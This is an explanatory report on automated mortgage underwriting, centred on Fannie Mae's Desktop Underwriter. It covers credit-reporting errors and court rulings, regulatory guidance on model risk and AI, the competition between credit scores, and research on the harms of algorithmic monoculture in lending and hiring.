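There is no sound estimate of how many people the error affected. Nelson cited 2.2 million short sales over several years, but that figure includes everyone who completed one. The error could harm only people who applied for a new mortgage after the shorter wait had ended but before the longer one had, applied to a lender that used DU, and would otherwise have qualified. Wu cites a study in which only 30 per cent of people who lost a home to foreclosure returned to the mortgage market within ten years. If short sellers behaved similarly, the number wrongly rejected was far below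 2.2 million, but it could still have been large.

### Who was liable?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. Shaw, Coke and Rydman argued that Experian had broken this law by using a vague code. To win, they had to show that their reports were either plainly wrong or misleading enough to affect lenders' decisions. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in 2018 because the codes 9 and 68 together meant a short sale, and it found that Fannie Mae had made the mistake.

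The plaintiffs also argued that Experian had known about the misreading and done nothing. The court replied that the law did not require a credit bureau to redesign its system because one customer ignored the manual, "even if that subscriber is as well known as Fannie Mae". It stressed that the other 14,999 customers were apparently reading the codes correctly. That comparison understates the problem, because many lenders relied on Fannie Mae's software.

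Richard and Kristin Zabriskie sued Fannie Mae. They had completed a short sale in April 2008, and between May 2012 and August 2013 they could not refinance the mortgage on their current home. Lenders ran eight DU reports on them, and only three wrongly reported a foreclosure. The reports differed because the credit bureaus had coded the same short sale in several ways, and only three of the entries used a 9. The three mistaken reports also correctly identified the short sale, so they listed two events when there had been only one.

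A shared system can therefore give the same people different results if its inputs differ. The couple might have been luckier with another lender, even one that also used DU, but they had no way of knowing which report would contain the 9.

A jury awarded the Zabriskies $30,000, and the trial court added more than $700,000 for their legal fees and costs. Fannie Mae appealed, and the Ninth Circuit reversed the judgment two to one. Its decision, as amended in October 2019, depended on whether Fannie Mae was a "consumer reporting agency", the legal term for organisations such as credit bureaus. The law defines these partly by their purpose, which must be to supply consumer reports to others. The majority held that Fannie Mae's purpose was to tell lenders which loans it would buy. Treating it as a credit bureau would also have required it to deal directly with borrowers, for example by providing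 trained staff to explain their files, although Congress had designed it to deal with lenders.

Judge Lasnik dissented. He wrote that the Zabriskies would probably have had no case if Fannie Mae had told lenders only whether it would buy the loan. But DU had also reported a foreclosure that appeared in none of the data it received. The majority answered that the message meant only that the credit report contained a certain code, but a lender reading the word "foreclosure" could hardly be expected to know that.

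Lasnik also pointed to DU's three possible recommendations: approved and eligible for sale, approved but ineligible, or referred with caution. If DU's only purpose were to identify loans Fannie Mae would buy, "eligible" and "ineligible" would be enough. The extra category gave lenders information about the borrower's risk, which they used to decide whether to lend.

The majority's reading fits the wording of the law, but the dissent better describes how lenders used DU. Under the two rulings, Experian was not liable because the mistake was Fannie Mae's, and Fannie Mae was not liable because it was not a credit bureau. Both decisions concerned only the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but Lasnik warned that the ruling for Fannie Mae left consumers without "any sort of recourse" for such errors.

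### One update for many lenders

In 2017, Fannie Mae removed another obstacle, one it had imposed on purpose. From December 2009, if a borrower's debt-to-income ratio (DTI) was between 45 and 50 per cent, the loan could be no more than 80 per cent of the home's value and the borrower needed savings equal to twelve months of mortgage payments, even if DU's risk model approved the loan. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Version 10.1* (2017) explains that the company had distrusted its model at high ratios because lenders had reported incomes and debts so badly before the crisis.

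The invented couple with the extra debts had a DTI of 48 per cent. Their loan was 77 per cent of the home's value, so they met the first condition. To meet the second, they would have needed about $32,700 in savings, counting property tax and insurance.

In April 2017, the Federal Housing Finance Agency told both companies to remove such restrictions for ratios up to 50 per cent, and Fannie Mae did so on 29 July. It also updated the risk model, which became stricter about high ratios combined with other weaknesses. Two of Fannie Mae's own examples show the effect:

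| | Strong credit | Weaker credit |
|---|---|---|
| DTI | 48% | 48% |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 80% | 90% |
| Savings, in months of payments | 6 | 0 |
| Credit score | 740 | 660 |
| Before the update | Approved but ineligible | Approved but ineligible |
| After the update | Approved and eligible | Referred with caution |

Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, used confidential Fannie Mae data to study the change. Before the update, about half of applications with ratios between 45 and 50 per cent failed to get DU's approval, compared with about 10 per cent of those with lower ratios. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared.

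To see whether lenders also approved more loans, Rahman compared counties where lenders used DU heavily with counties where they used it less. Approval rates had followed similar paths before 2017, then rose faster in the counties that used DU more. The estimates imply an increase of 5 percentage points in a county where every application went through DU. Since 46 per cent of applications went through it in 2016, the overall increase would be about 2.3 points.

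That may be somewhat high. Fannie Mae expected the change to make only 3 to 4 per cent of DU applications newly eligible, which is less than 5 points even if lenders approved all of them. Rahman suggests that some borrowers with ratios above 50 per cent reduced them to get under the limit.

The increase was smaller in states with more loan officers per applicant and larger in counties where more lenders handled applications without human contact. This suggests that loan officers had been helping some borrowers get around the restriction. Manual underwriting rarely did the same for people with short sales.

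Rahman found no clear rise in defaults. The study compared loans just above and below the 45 per cent line, made within seven months of the update, and counted borrowers who fell 90 days behind within two years. The estimated increase was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, but the data cannot rule out an increase of 0.36 points, which would be more than a quarter of the usual rate of 1.3 per cent. The housing market was strong in those years. Rahman found no increase even where unemployment had grown fastest, but a national downturn would have been a harder test. Because Fannie Mae changed the risk model at the same time, the study cannot show what would have happened if it had lifted the restriction alone.

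The change affected many loans that Fannie Mae did not buy. The FHFA Office of Inspector General's *An Overview of Enterprise Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2019) found that more than half of the loans Freddie Mac bought each year had gone through DU. Freddie Mac had accepted ratios up to 50 per cent without a separate restriction since 2010, but its purchases of such loans also rose after Fannie Mae's update. Freddie Mac and the regulator attributed the rise largely to DU. Freddie Mac's more flexible policy had given borrowers less of an alternative than it seemed to, because so many of its lenders were using Fannie Mae's software.

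A central update can spread a mistake as quickly as a correction. After July 2017, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought more loans that combined a high debt-to-income (DTI) ratio with other risks, such as a low credit score. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fannie Mae Updates DU After Surge in High-DTI Loans* (2018) reports that the surge caused an uproar among some private mortgage insurers, and that Fannie Mae changed Desktop Underwriter (DU) again in March 2018.

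## What did regulators learn from automated underwriting?

Fannie Mae's July 2017 update to Desktop Underwriter (DU) changed both the legal status of some loans and the company's willingness to buy them. From 2014 to 2021, federal rules gave special protection to loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would accept, and lenders could use the companies' software to show that a loan qualified. These rules were among several measures since the 2008 crisis that affect underwriting models. Most of the measures deal with whether one firm's model is sound, and very few consider how many firms depend on it.

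### When a software update moved a legal line

During the subprime boom, many lenders made loans without checking whether the borrower could afford them. In 2010 Congress required lenders to make a reasonable check, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote the detailed rule, which took effect in January 2014. A lender that skips the check can owe the borrower up to three years of interest and fees, among other damages. On the invented couple's $340,000 loan at 6.6 per cent, three years of interest would be about $66,000.

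Lenders could avoid most of this risk by making a "qualified mortgage". If a loan met that definition and its interest rate was close to the market average, a court had to accept that the lender had checked properly. The ordinary definition set a maximum debt-to-income ratio (DTI) of 43 per cent and ruled out features such as interest-only payments. The CFPB worried that the limit would cut off too much lending while the market was still weak, so it added a temporary exemption that let a loan above 43 per cent qualify if it was eligible for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy. Lenders could use a recommendation from DU or Loan Prospector (LP) to show that a loan was eligible, and they did not have to sell it.

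Suppose the couple have the higher DTI of 48 per cent and enough savings for six months of payments. In early July 2017, Fannie Mae would have required twelve months, so DU would have rated the loan ineligible. From 29 July, DU would probably have rated the same loan eligible. A bank could then rely on DU for legal protection even if it planned to keep the loan, although neither Congress nor the CFPB had changed the rule. After Fannie Mae tightened DU in March 2018, some applicants with high DTIs and other weaknesses could no longer qualify this way.

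A loan needed only one company's approval, and Freddie Mac already accepted ratios up to 50 per cent, so some of these loans would have qualified anyway. But many of the lenders that sold to Freddie Mac also relied on DU.

The exemption determined which loans had legal protection. A loan outside both definitions was still lawful if the lender was prepared to defend its own judgment in court, but few lenders were. In a 2019 review, the CFPB estimated that the rule had eliminated roughly two-thirds of home-purchase loans to borrowers with debt-to-income ratios above 43 per cent whom the two companies would not accept. By the CFPB's estimate, the companies bought or guaranteed about 957,000 loans made in 2018 with ratios above that limit, or 16 per cent of all new first mortgages. Loans with ratios above 45 per cent rose from well under a tenth of Fannie Mae's purchases before the 2017 update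 to about a fifth by early 2018.

So a rule meant to make lenders more careful gave them another reason to follow the shared systems. In July 2021 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stopped accepting new applications that relied on the exemption, and the CFPB replaced the 43 per cent limit with a test based on the loan's price. Most loans now qualify if their annual percentage rate is less than 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark for similar loans, whatever underwriting system the lender used. Lenders still have a reason to follow the two companies' guides, though. If they verify income and debts by the methods in either guide, or in a few government manuals, they are safe from a claim that they verified them badly.

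### Guidance written for one bank at a time

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that bankers know as SR 11-7. It covers model risk, the risk of losing money by relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The agencies told banks to validate their models before and during use and to keep a list of them. They also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. A bank that bought a model was supposed to ask the vendor for evidence that it worked, monitor the results, and have a plan in case the vendor withdrew the model.

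On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps validation, effective challenge and the principle that banks should understand the models they buy. But it is much less binding, because non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

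The agencies also left generative AI and AI agents out of it, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to manage these with their general risk controls. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of the same date, the agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, issued while DU and LP were spreading.

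A bank would have trouble applying the new guidance to DU. The guidance says banks should understand a vendor model's design and the data behind it, but it also acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data and methods. The bank can still do outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what later happened. This might help a large bank notice if DU was approving too many bad loans. Mistaken rejections are harder to find because rejected applicants leave no repayment record.

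The guidance might also have missed the short-sale error because it defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, and excludes simple "deterministic rule-based processes". DU's risk scorecard clearly fits the definition, but DU's instruction to treat a 9 in the payment history as a foreclosure looks more like one of the excluded rules, even though it harmed the people it affected as much as a bad statistical model would have.

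The agencies come closest to addressing monoculture when they tell banks to consider their models together as well as separately. They warn about "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies", wording they kept from 2011. The warning concerns the models inside one bank. If a bank uses the same house-price forecast for its mortgages and its home-equity loans, for example, one bad forecast will damage both. A hundred banks could each follow this advice and all still depend on DU, and the agencies do not ask anyone to count how many do. The guidance also does not cover the specialist mortgage companies, such as Rocket Mortgage and United Wholesale Mortgage (UWM), that make many American home loans.

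### Supervising the owner of the system

A lender can learn only so much about DU, so it makes sense to supervise the company that owns it. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which now operates as U.S. Federal Housing, gave Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guidance on model risk in 2013 and followed it with an advisory bulletin on AI and machine learning in 2022. According to National Mortgage Professional's *AI Governance in Mortgage Banking*, the bulletin's subjects include data quality, bias, whether people can explain a model's output, and model drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change).

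This approach avoids several of the banks' difficulties. FHFA can question the people who write the code, and Fannie Mae sees applications from lenders across the country, so its data may show patterns that no single lender could detect.

But guidance on a company's model risk focuses on what could hurt the company. The short-sale error mostly hurt borrowers, and the *Zabriskie* ruling later left them without a claim against Fannie Mae under credit-reporting law. A supervisor checking only whether DU protected Fannie Mae from losses might well have approved of the rule behind the error, because the rule was cautious.

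The two companies now act somewhat like regulators themselves by setting rules for lenders' use of AI. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Freddie Mac announced rules for its lenders and servicers in December 2025, effective 3 March 2026. Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) followed in April and took effect in August, and the company updated it in October. Under the April text, any lender that uses AI to make or service loans for Fannie Mae must have written policies on it, and someone must be responsible for those policies and review them at least once a year. The lender must hold its vendors to standards that are just as protective, and must tell Fannie Mae on request what AI it uses, for what purpose and with what safeguards.

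Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* points out that lenders, including those that are not banks, must now meet these requirements to be able to sell their loans. Fannie Mae's April text makes no exception for generative AI, which the bank regulators left out of their own guidance. The buyers of the loans therefore regulate its use in mortgage lending, through the same sort of contract that once spread the credit-score cutoff of 620 across the industry.

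The duty to disclose could help reveal when lenders depend on the same supplier. Suppose 200 lenders use the same AI product to read payslips, and it counts one-off bonuses as regular pay. DU would receive inflated incomes from all 200, even if each lender had a good policy on AI. If Fannie Mae asked all its lenders which products they used, it could spot the common supplier. The April letter gives it the power to ask but does not commit it to compiling a list of those products.

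### What the lending records reveal

Before 2018, the government's mortgage records lacked credit scores and debt-to-income ratios. When the records showed that lenders rejected Black applicants more often, lenders could reply that the missing information explained the difference, and outsiders could not check. The CFPB's revised reporting rule added this information and also required lenders to report which automated system they had used and its result. Many small banks and credit unions do not have to report these items.

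To protect borrowers' privacy, the CFPB publishes the name of the system used for each application but withholds the system's recommendation and the applicant's credit score. Anyone can therefore count how many applications went through DU, but only regulators and researchers with special access can see how often lenders followed its recommendations.

Outsiders can draw only limited conclusions from the public mortgage records. The Markup, a news organisation, used the records for 2019 and reported in 2021 that lenders were 80 per cent more likely to reject Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. *An AI fair policy lending agenda for the federal financial regulators* (Akinwumi, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) cites the investigation as a reason for concern about the GSEs' systems and the older FICO score. But The Markup could not adjust for credit scores or see what the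 software had recommended. Bhutta and colleagues could do both, and so separated the software's part in the gap from the lenders' part.

Akinwumi and colleagues want regulators to go further and expect lenders to test their models for disparate impact. This is the legal term for a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more than others when the business does not need the rule or could use a less harmful one. They also want lenders to search for alternatives that work as well and discriminate less. Two of the five authors run a company that sells such tests, though the proposal follows from existing law. When lenders share a system, its owner is the obvious place to start. If Fannie Mae found a fairer version of DU that was just as accurate, it could give that version to every lender that uses the system.

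The reporting rule comes closest of all the measures to showing dependence, because it requires lenders to report which system they used. But the records cannot show whether every lender is rejecting the same people, because they have no common identifier for each borrower. If three lenders reject one person, the records look the same as if they had rejected three different people.

### A second credit score

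Only one recent reform tried to replace a single shared component with a choice. For about two decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted just one family of credit scores, now called Classic FICO. Congress passed a law in 2018 to make competition possible. In July 2025, FHFA announced that the companies would also accept VantageScore 4.0, from a firm that the three main credit bureaus own jointly.

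A trial of VantageScore 4.0 with up to 50 lenders began in May 2026, and Fannie Mae's *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026) opened the score to all its lenders on 9 September. The lender chooses one kind of score for each loan and must use it for every borrower on that loan. Baynes (2026), in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*, reports that a newer FICO score, 10T, is due to enter a trial in December 2027. It should become widely available in September 2028, when Classic FICO should be retired. Both VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T look at how a borrower's debts have changed over time and can take account of rent payments.

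Lenders have taken up VantageScore quickly, but reports of how much they use it are hard to reconcile. *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that it was used in 37 per cent of the conventional applications that lenders created in DU in September, and in just over 9 per cent of the loans the two companies securitised during the trial. VantageScore's own figures for its share of securitised loans, given in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026), are 5 per cent for September and more than 20 per cent for October. Applications take weeks to become securities, which may explain part of the difference. A few large firms have driven the growth. *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that on one day in August, more than 30 per cent of the loans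 that UWM and Rocket each sent to the two companies used the new score.

Supporters mostly cite price and access. FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, accuses FICO of raising the price of a score by 1,800 per cent since 2020 because it had no competitor. A UWM executive described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge higher upfront fees on loans with lower scores, so such a borrower could save thousands of dollars with the higher score. But a loan originator quoted in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Liezel Once, 2026) says people with long credit histories can score lower on VantageScore.

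The main objection is that lenders will pick whichever score is higher. Glowacki, Huff and Ludden (2025), in *"Lender choice" introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting*, tested this for the actuarial firm Milliman on 45 million past loans that had both scores. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower ever fell 90 days behind. Here is what happened to loans with a Classic FICO score from 680 to 699 when they replaced each loan's score with the higher of the two:

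| Loans | Number | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| In the 680–699 band on Classic FICO | 2.97 million | 7.1% |
| Moved up to a higher band | 1.78 million | 5.5% |
| Stayed in the band | 1.19 million | 9.6% |
| Moved in from lower bands | 0.62 million | 9.3% |
| In the band after the change | 1.82 million | 9.5% |

Safer borrowers left the band and riskier ones entered it, so its default rate rose by a third. Across all the bands, the increase averaged about 30 per cent. The total number of defaults did not change, because these were the same loans sorted into different bands. VantageScore's *Mortgage Credit Score Competition vs. the Myth of "Credit Score Gaming"* similarly argues in its defence that a choice of scores does not alter a borrower's underlying risk.

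That is true, but it does not address the objection, which is about what the GSEs charge for the risk. With higher scores and the same fee schedule, they collect less money to cover the same losses. Glowacki and colleagues cite an estimate from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that fees would fall by 10 to 13 per cent. To make up the difference, the GSEs would have to charge more for loans generally. At first they guarded against this by making lenders subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee. In the Milliman data, the higher of the two scores also exceeded Classic FICO by an average of 20 points. The GSEs dropped the deduction from 1 October 2026.

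The 30 per cent figure is probably an upper estimate for these loans, since it assumes that lenders always check both scores and use the higher one. The data also start in 2013, after the housing crash, and include only borrowers who got a loan under Classic FICO. Milliman is not neutral either, since FICO commissioned its related study of the two newer scores, *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026). Still, the basic result follows from choosing the higher of two imperfect scores, and it would be surprising if it went away with better data.

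The same study shows that Classic FICO and VantageScore together predict default better than Classic FICO alone. Among borrowers with a Classic FICO score between 680 and 699, those with a VantageScore just above 700 defaulted at a rate of 6.8 per cent, and those with 780 or more at 3.3 per cent. FHFA's 2022 plan would have required lenders to supply both FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 with every loan, the ABA Banking Journal reported at the time. Under the present rules, lenders can send only the more favourable score, so the GSEs can receive different scores for different loans without the added accuracy of having both for each one.

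The choice of scores also adds fairly little variety. FICO, arguing for its own product, notes that the two newer scores "have access to the exact same credit bureau sources", so a mistake in a bureau's file can lower both. DU analyses the entries in the credit report directly, so the choice of score affects a loan's price more than it affects DU's assessment of the loan's risk.

FHFA may even reduce the variety of credit reports that lenders use. Lenders normally buy reports from all three bureaus, and brokers complained in January that this could cost more than $200. According to National Mortgage Professional's *FHFA Opens VantageScore To All GSE Lenders, Eyes Credit Report Overhaul* (2026), the agency is considering letting lenders use two reports or only one. This would save money, but a lender that sees only one report cannot notice when the bureaus disagree, as they did about the Zabriskies'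 short sale.

### The comparison that supervisors do not make

None of these measures requires anyone to find out how similar lenders' decisions are, and no American supervisor appears to publish such a figure. The closest is the FHFA inspector general's finding that most of Freddie Mac's loans had passed through DU. This shows how many lenders shared a system, but not how often they would have reached different decisions without it. Financial authorities' warnings about banks' reliance on a few AI suppliers have the same limitation.

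FHFA could fairly easily measure how often DU and LP reject the same applicants by removing the names from a batch of old applications and running them through both systems. If each system rejected 10 per cent and the decisions were unrelated, about 1 per cent of applications would be rejected by both. If the real figure were 7 per cent, much of the overlap would be sensible agreement about bad risks, so FHFA would then need to look at applicants who later got a loan elsewhere and repaid it. An unusually large overlap among those applicants would point to shared mistakes. Freddie Mac's researchers did something similar in the early 2000s when they ran the same applications through successive versions of LP. Adding several large lenders' own rules to the test would show how much choice applicants have.

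A high figure would not by itself justify forcing lenders to use different standards. Investors buy mortgage securities without inspecting each loan partly because the loans meet a common standard, and this makes it easier for lenders to raise money. Common rules also leave less room for lenders to treat similar applicants differently. Returning to unaided human judgment, which did badly in Freddie Mac's test, would help hardly anyone. The credit-score reform also shows that when firms can choose between standards, they have an incentive to choose the one that makes the loan look better.

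Uniform standards are most clearly useful for the facts that go into a decision. The short-sale error came from too little standardisation as well as too much. A single agreed code for short sales would have protected borrowers whichever underwriting system their lender used, while leaving every lender free to decide how much a short sale should count.

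## When does sharing one algorithm do harm?

Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of sound applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all three reject a given sound applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose all three switch to the same system, which wrongly rejects only 4 per cent of sound applicants. Each lender makes less than half as many mistakes, but that 4 per cent cannot get a loan from any of them.

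For 1,000 sound applicants who each apply to all three lenders, the results look like this:

| | Separate systems | Shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken rejections by each lender | 100 | 40 |
| Mistaken rejections in total | 300 | 120 |
| People with at least one mistaken rejection | 271 | 40 |
| People who get no loan at all | 1 | 40 |

Applicants who try only one lender are better off with the shared system, which cuts their risk of a mistaken rejection from 10 to 4 per cent. Those who try two are safer with separate systems, because the risk that both lenders mistakenly reject them is 1 per cent rather than 4.

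### What partial correlation does

Real lenders' mistakes are neither unrelated nor identical. To see what partial correlation does, suppose that in a fraction c of cases something the lenders share settles all three decisions at once, and that otherwise they decide independently. If each lender still wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound applicants, then

chance of three mistaken rejections = c × 10% + (1 − c) × 0.1%

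Here c is also the correlation between any two lenders' mistakes.

| Correlation between lenders' mistakes | Sound applicants whom all three reject |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.1% |
| 0.4 | 4.1% |
| 1 | 10% |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes rejection by every lender eleven times as common. At 0.4, the separate lenders leave about as many sound applicants without a loan as the shared system does, and each lender still makes more than twice as many mistakes as that system. The case against a monoculture therefore depends on how varied lenders' decisions would be without it.

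Some evidence on correlated decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million job applications that the screening firm pymetrics assessed for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics compared their play with that of at least 50 people already doing the job. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", which usually ended the application. Most employers had their own models, but twelve of the games were the same for every job, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days.

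The models rejected about 42 per cent of applications on average. If those decisions had been unrelated, roughly 3 per cent of people who applied for four jobs would have been rejected from all four, and about 1 in 6,000 of those who applied for ten would have been rejected from all ten. The actual figures were 10 per cent and 4 per cent. Some positions were stricter than others, but the researchers allowed for this in their own comparison and still found far more people rejected everywhere they applied than chance would produce.

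They also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant would have passed at least 52 models, but people do not apply for every job. When the researchers considered only jobs that shared applicants with those each person had already applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the rate of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

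Bommasani and colleagues could not measure how good the applicants were, and even perfect models would repeatedly reject someone who suited few of the jobs. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies, and total rejection was about as common as expected by chance. But the economists had made the applications equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons for employers to agree. The excess of total rejections at pymetrics is real, but the study cannot show how much of it came from shared mistakes.

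### How a better algorithm can make everyone's choices worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan found a different kind of harm, to the firms themselves. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or a shared algorithm, which would give both firms the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

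Suppose two firms are ranking three candidates. Candidate A is worth 10 to either firm, B is worth 5 and C nothing. The correct ranking is therefore A, B, C, but a faulty ranking puts A last, giving B, C, A. Each firm's own evaluator produces the faulty ranking 20 per cent of the time, independently of the other's, while an algorithm shared by both firms produces it 6 per cent of the time.

If both firms use their own evaluators, they miss A only when both rankings are faulty, which happens 4 per cent of the time. If both use the algorithm, they miss A whenever it is wrong, which is 6 per cent of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire, depending on what the two firms do:

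| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 7.30 | 7.09 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.79 | 7.20 |

A firm gains by choosing the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms choose it and get 7.20 each. They would get 7.30 each if both used their own evaluators, even though those evaluators are worse. A firm that switches back alone gets only 7.09.

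Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under fairly general conditions. As the algorithm's accuracy rises from the evaluators' level, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either method. But a firm using its own evaluator would do better if its rival also gave up the algorithm, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. So at that point, and at slightly higher levels of accuracy, both firms would gain by giving up the algorithm together.

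The effect occurs only when the algorithm is better than the alternatives, but not by too much. In the invented case, if the algorithm were wrong less than 4 per cent of the time, both firms would be better off sharing it. The losses in the paper's own examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, the average hire is worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it, and in another example the loss is about 4 per cent. Under one standard model of how rankings go wrong, sharing has no effect.

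Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (The 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) They show that, for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings, the best possible total is at most twice what firms achieve when each chooses its ranking selfishly.

The argument starts with the candidates the firms would hire in the best arrangement. If rivals have already hired at least half of them by value, the total value hired is at least half the best possible. Otherwise, more than half of that value is still available when the firms choose, and they could get it by switching methods. Since they don't want to switch, they must already be hiring candidates worth at least as much.

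This reassuring result about hiring does not carry over directly to loans, because the proof assumes that no candidate has negative value, and a borrower who defaults has negative value to the lender. Kleinberg and Raghavan construct cases with negative values in which sharing turns an overall gain into an overall loss. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that each ranking puts any two candidates in the right order more often than the wrong one. A ranking with a strong bias against some good candidates can violate this assumption, and the loss then has no fixed limit.

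### The objection to systemic exclusion

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman object to monoculture on moral grounds. In their view, a single lender that uses an arbitrary criterion does not usually wrong the people it rejects, unless the criterion is something like race. The lender loses some good customers, who borrow elsewhere. But if every lender uses the same arbitrary criterion, those people cannot get credit at all. Creel and Hellman call this systemic exclusion, and they argue that harm on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary criterion cannot provide.

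The usual tests for discrimination may not detect the problem, because the people it affects need not belong to any recognised group. Greater accuracy does not necessarily solve it either, because the shared system can make fewer mistakes with everyone else and still shut out the 40 sound applicants. Fannie Mae's misreading of short sales, which affected the same borrowers at one lender after another, is a good example of the problem Creel and Hellman describe.

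*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) develops the objection using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision that people must get past to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities and controls access more strictly. The paper borrows the example of a society in which only warriors live well and a single test at sixteen decides who becomes one. Making the test fairer would help, but children with other talents would still have no route to a good life. The remedy is to create more routes, and more than one way of assessing people for each. By these criteria, Desktop Underwriter (DU) affects a great many people but does not control access completely, since a lender can still underwrite a loan by hand.

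### If the number of places is fixed

In the arithmetic at the start of this section, switching to a shared system reduced the number of loans. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, point out that this cannot happen when the number of places is fixed. If 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs and employers fill every job, 500 people are left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm.

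Applicants need a higher score when firms score them independently than when firms share a score. Suppose 100 equally good applicants apply to ten firms with five places each, so any differences in score are luck. With a shared score, the firms fill their 50 places with the top half. If each firm instead scored applicants independently and accepted its own top half, nearly everyone would get an offer and there would not be enough places. The firms would have to become stricter until each accepted only about 7 per cent of applicants, so each applicant would have more chances of an offer but a smaller chance at each firm.

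Sharing an algorithm affects who misses out. In Peng and Garg's model, applicants differ in ability and every score contains some error. When each firm scores applicants separately, an applicant needs only one good score. A strong applicant is very likely to get one if there are enough firms, so almost all the places go to the strongest people. With a single shared score, some strong applicants get a low score at every firm, and weaker ones take their places. If there are enough firms, separate scores select stronger applicants even when the shared score is more accurate than any of them.

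An important exception is when scores are occasionally wildly wrong. A weak applicant can then be accepted because of one mistakenly high score, and with enough firms, ability hardly matters.

Applicants also gain something from a shared algorithm. Anyone who passes the shared cutoff passes it everywhere and can take the job they like most. Applying to more firms does not improve anyone's chances, so people who are able to submit many applications lose an advantage. An applicant who badly needs a job, even a mediocre one, may still prefer that each firm score applicants separately.

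### A defence of monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics have overstated the problem. They consider an extreme case in which algorithms make every hiring decision without human review. If that is tolerable, they reason, milder forms of monoculture probably are too.

**Exclusion.** Their main reply is that rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all, even when every firm uses the same ranking. Once the top candidate has taken a job, the runner-up is first in line at the next firm. In their example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C. A shared ranking can take six forms, and C comes last in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and C misses out in 12. C's chance of ending up without a job is one in three either way. With separate rankings,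 C can miss out without coming last on either list. If one firm ranks the candidates A, C, B and the other ranks them B, C, A, the firms hire A and B.

The example shows that sharing an algorithm need not increase the number of people who miss out, but it cannot show whether the right people miss out, because it treats every ranking as equally likely. On that question, Peng and Garg's result favours separate systems.

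Monoculture might still be more likely to exclude a whole racial or social group, since one algorithm is more likely to have a bias than ninety are to share it. Hedden and Raghavan answer that this depends on how the algorithms rank applicants. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the very bottom, sharing one would guarantee that a group was excluded. If none did, sharing one would prevent such exclusion, whereas separate algorithms could still exclude a group by accident. A shared algorithm also makes discrimination easier to detect.

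Another version of the objection concerns people who are rejected year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings change. When firms rank candidates separately, their rankings can also change without helping the people they rejected. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one ranks the candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. Neither firm's first choice is B, and that remains true if both reverse their rankings the next year.

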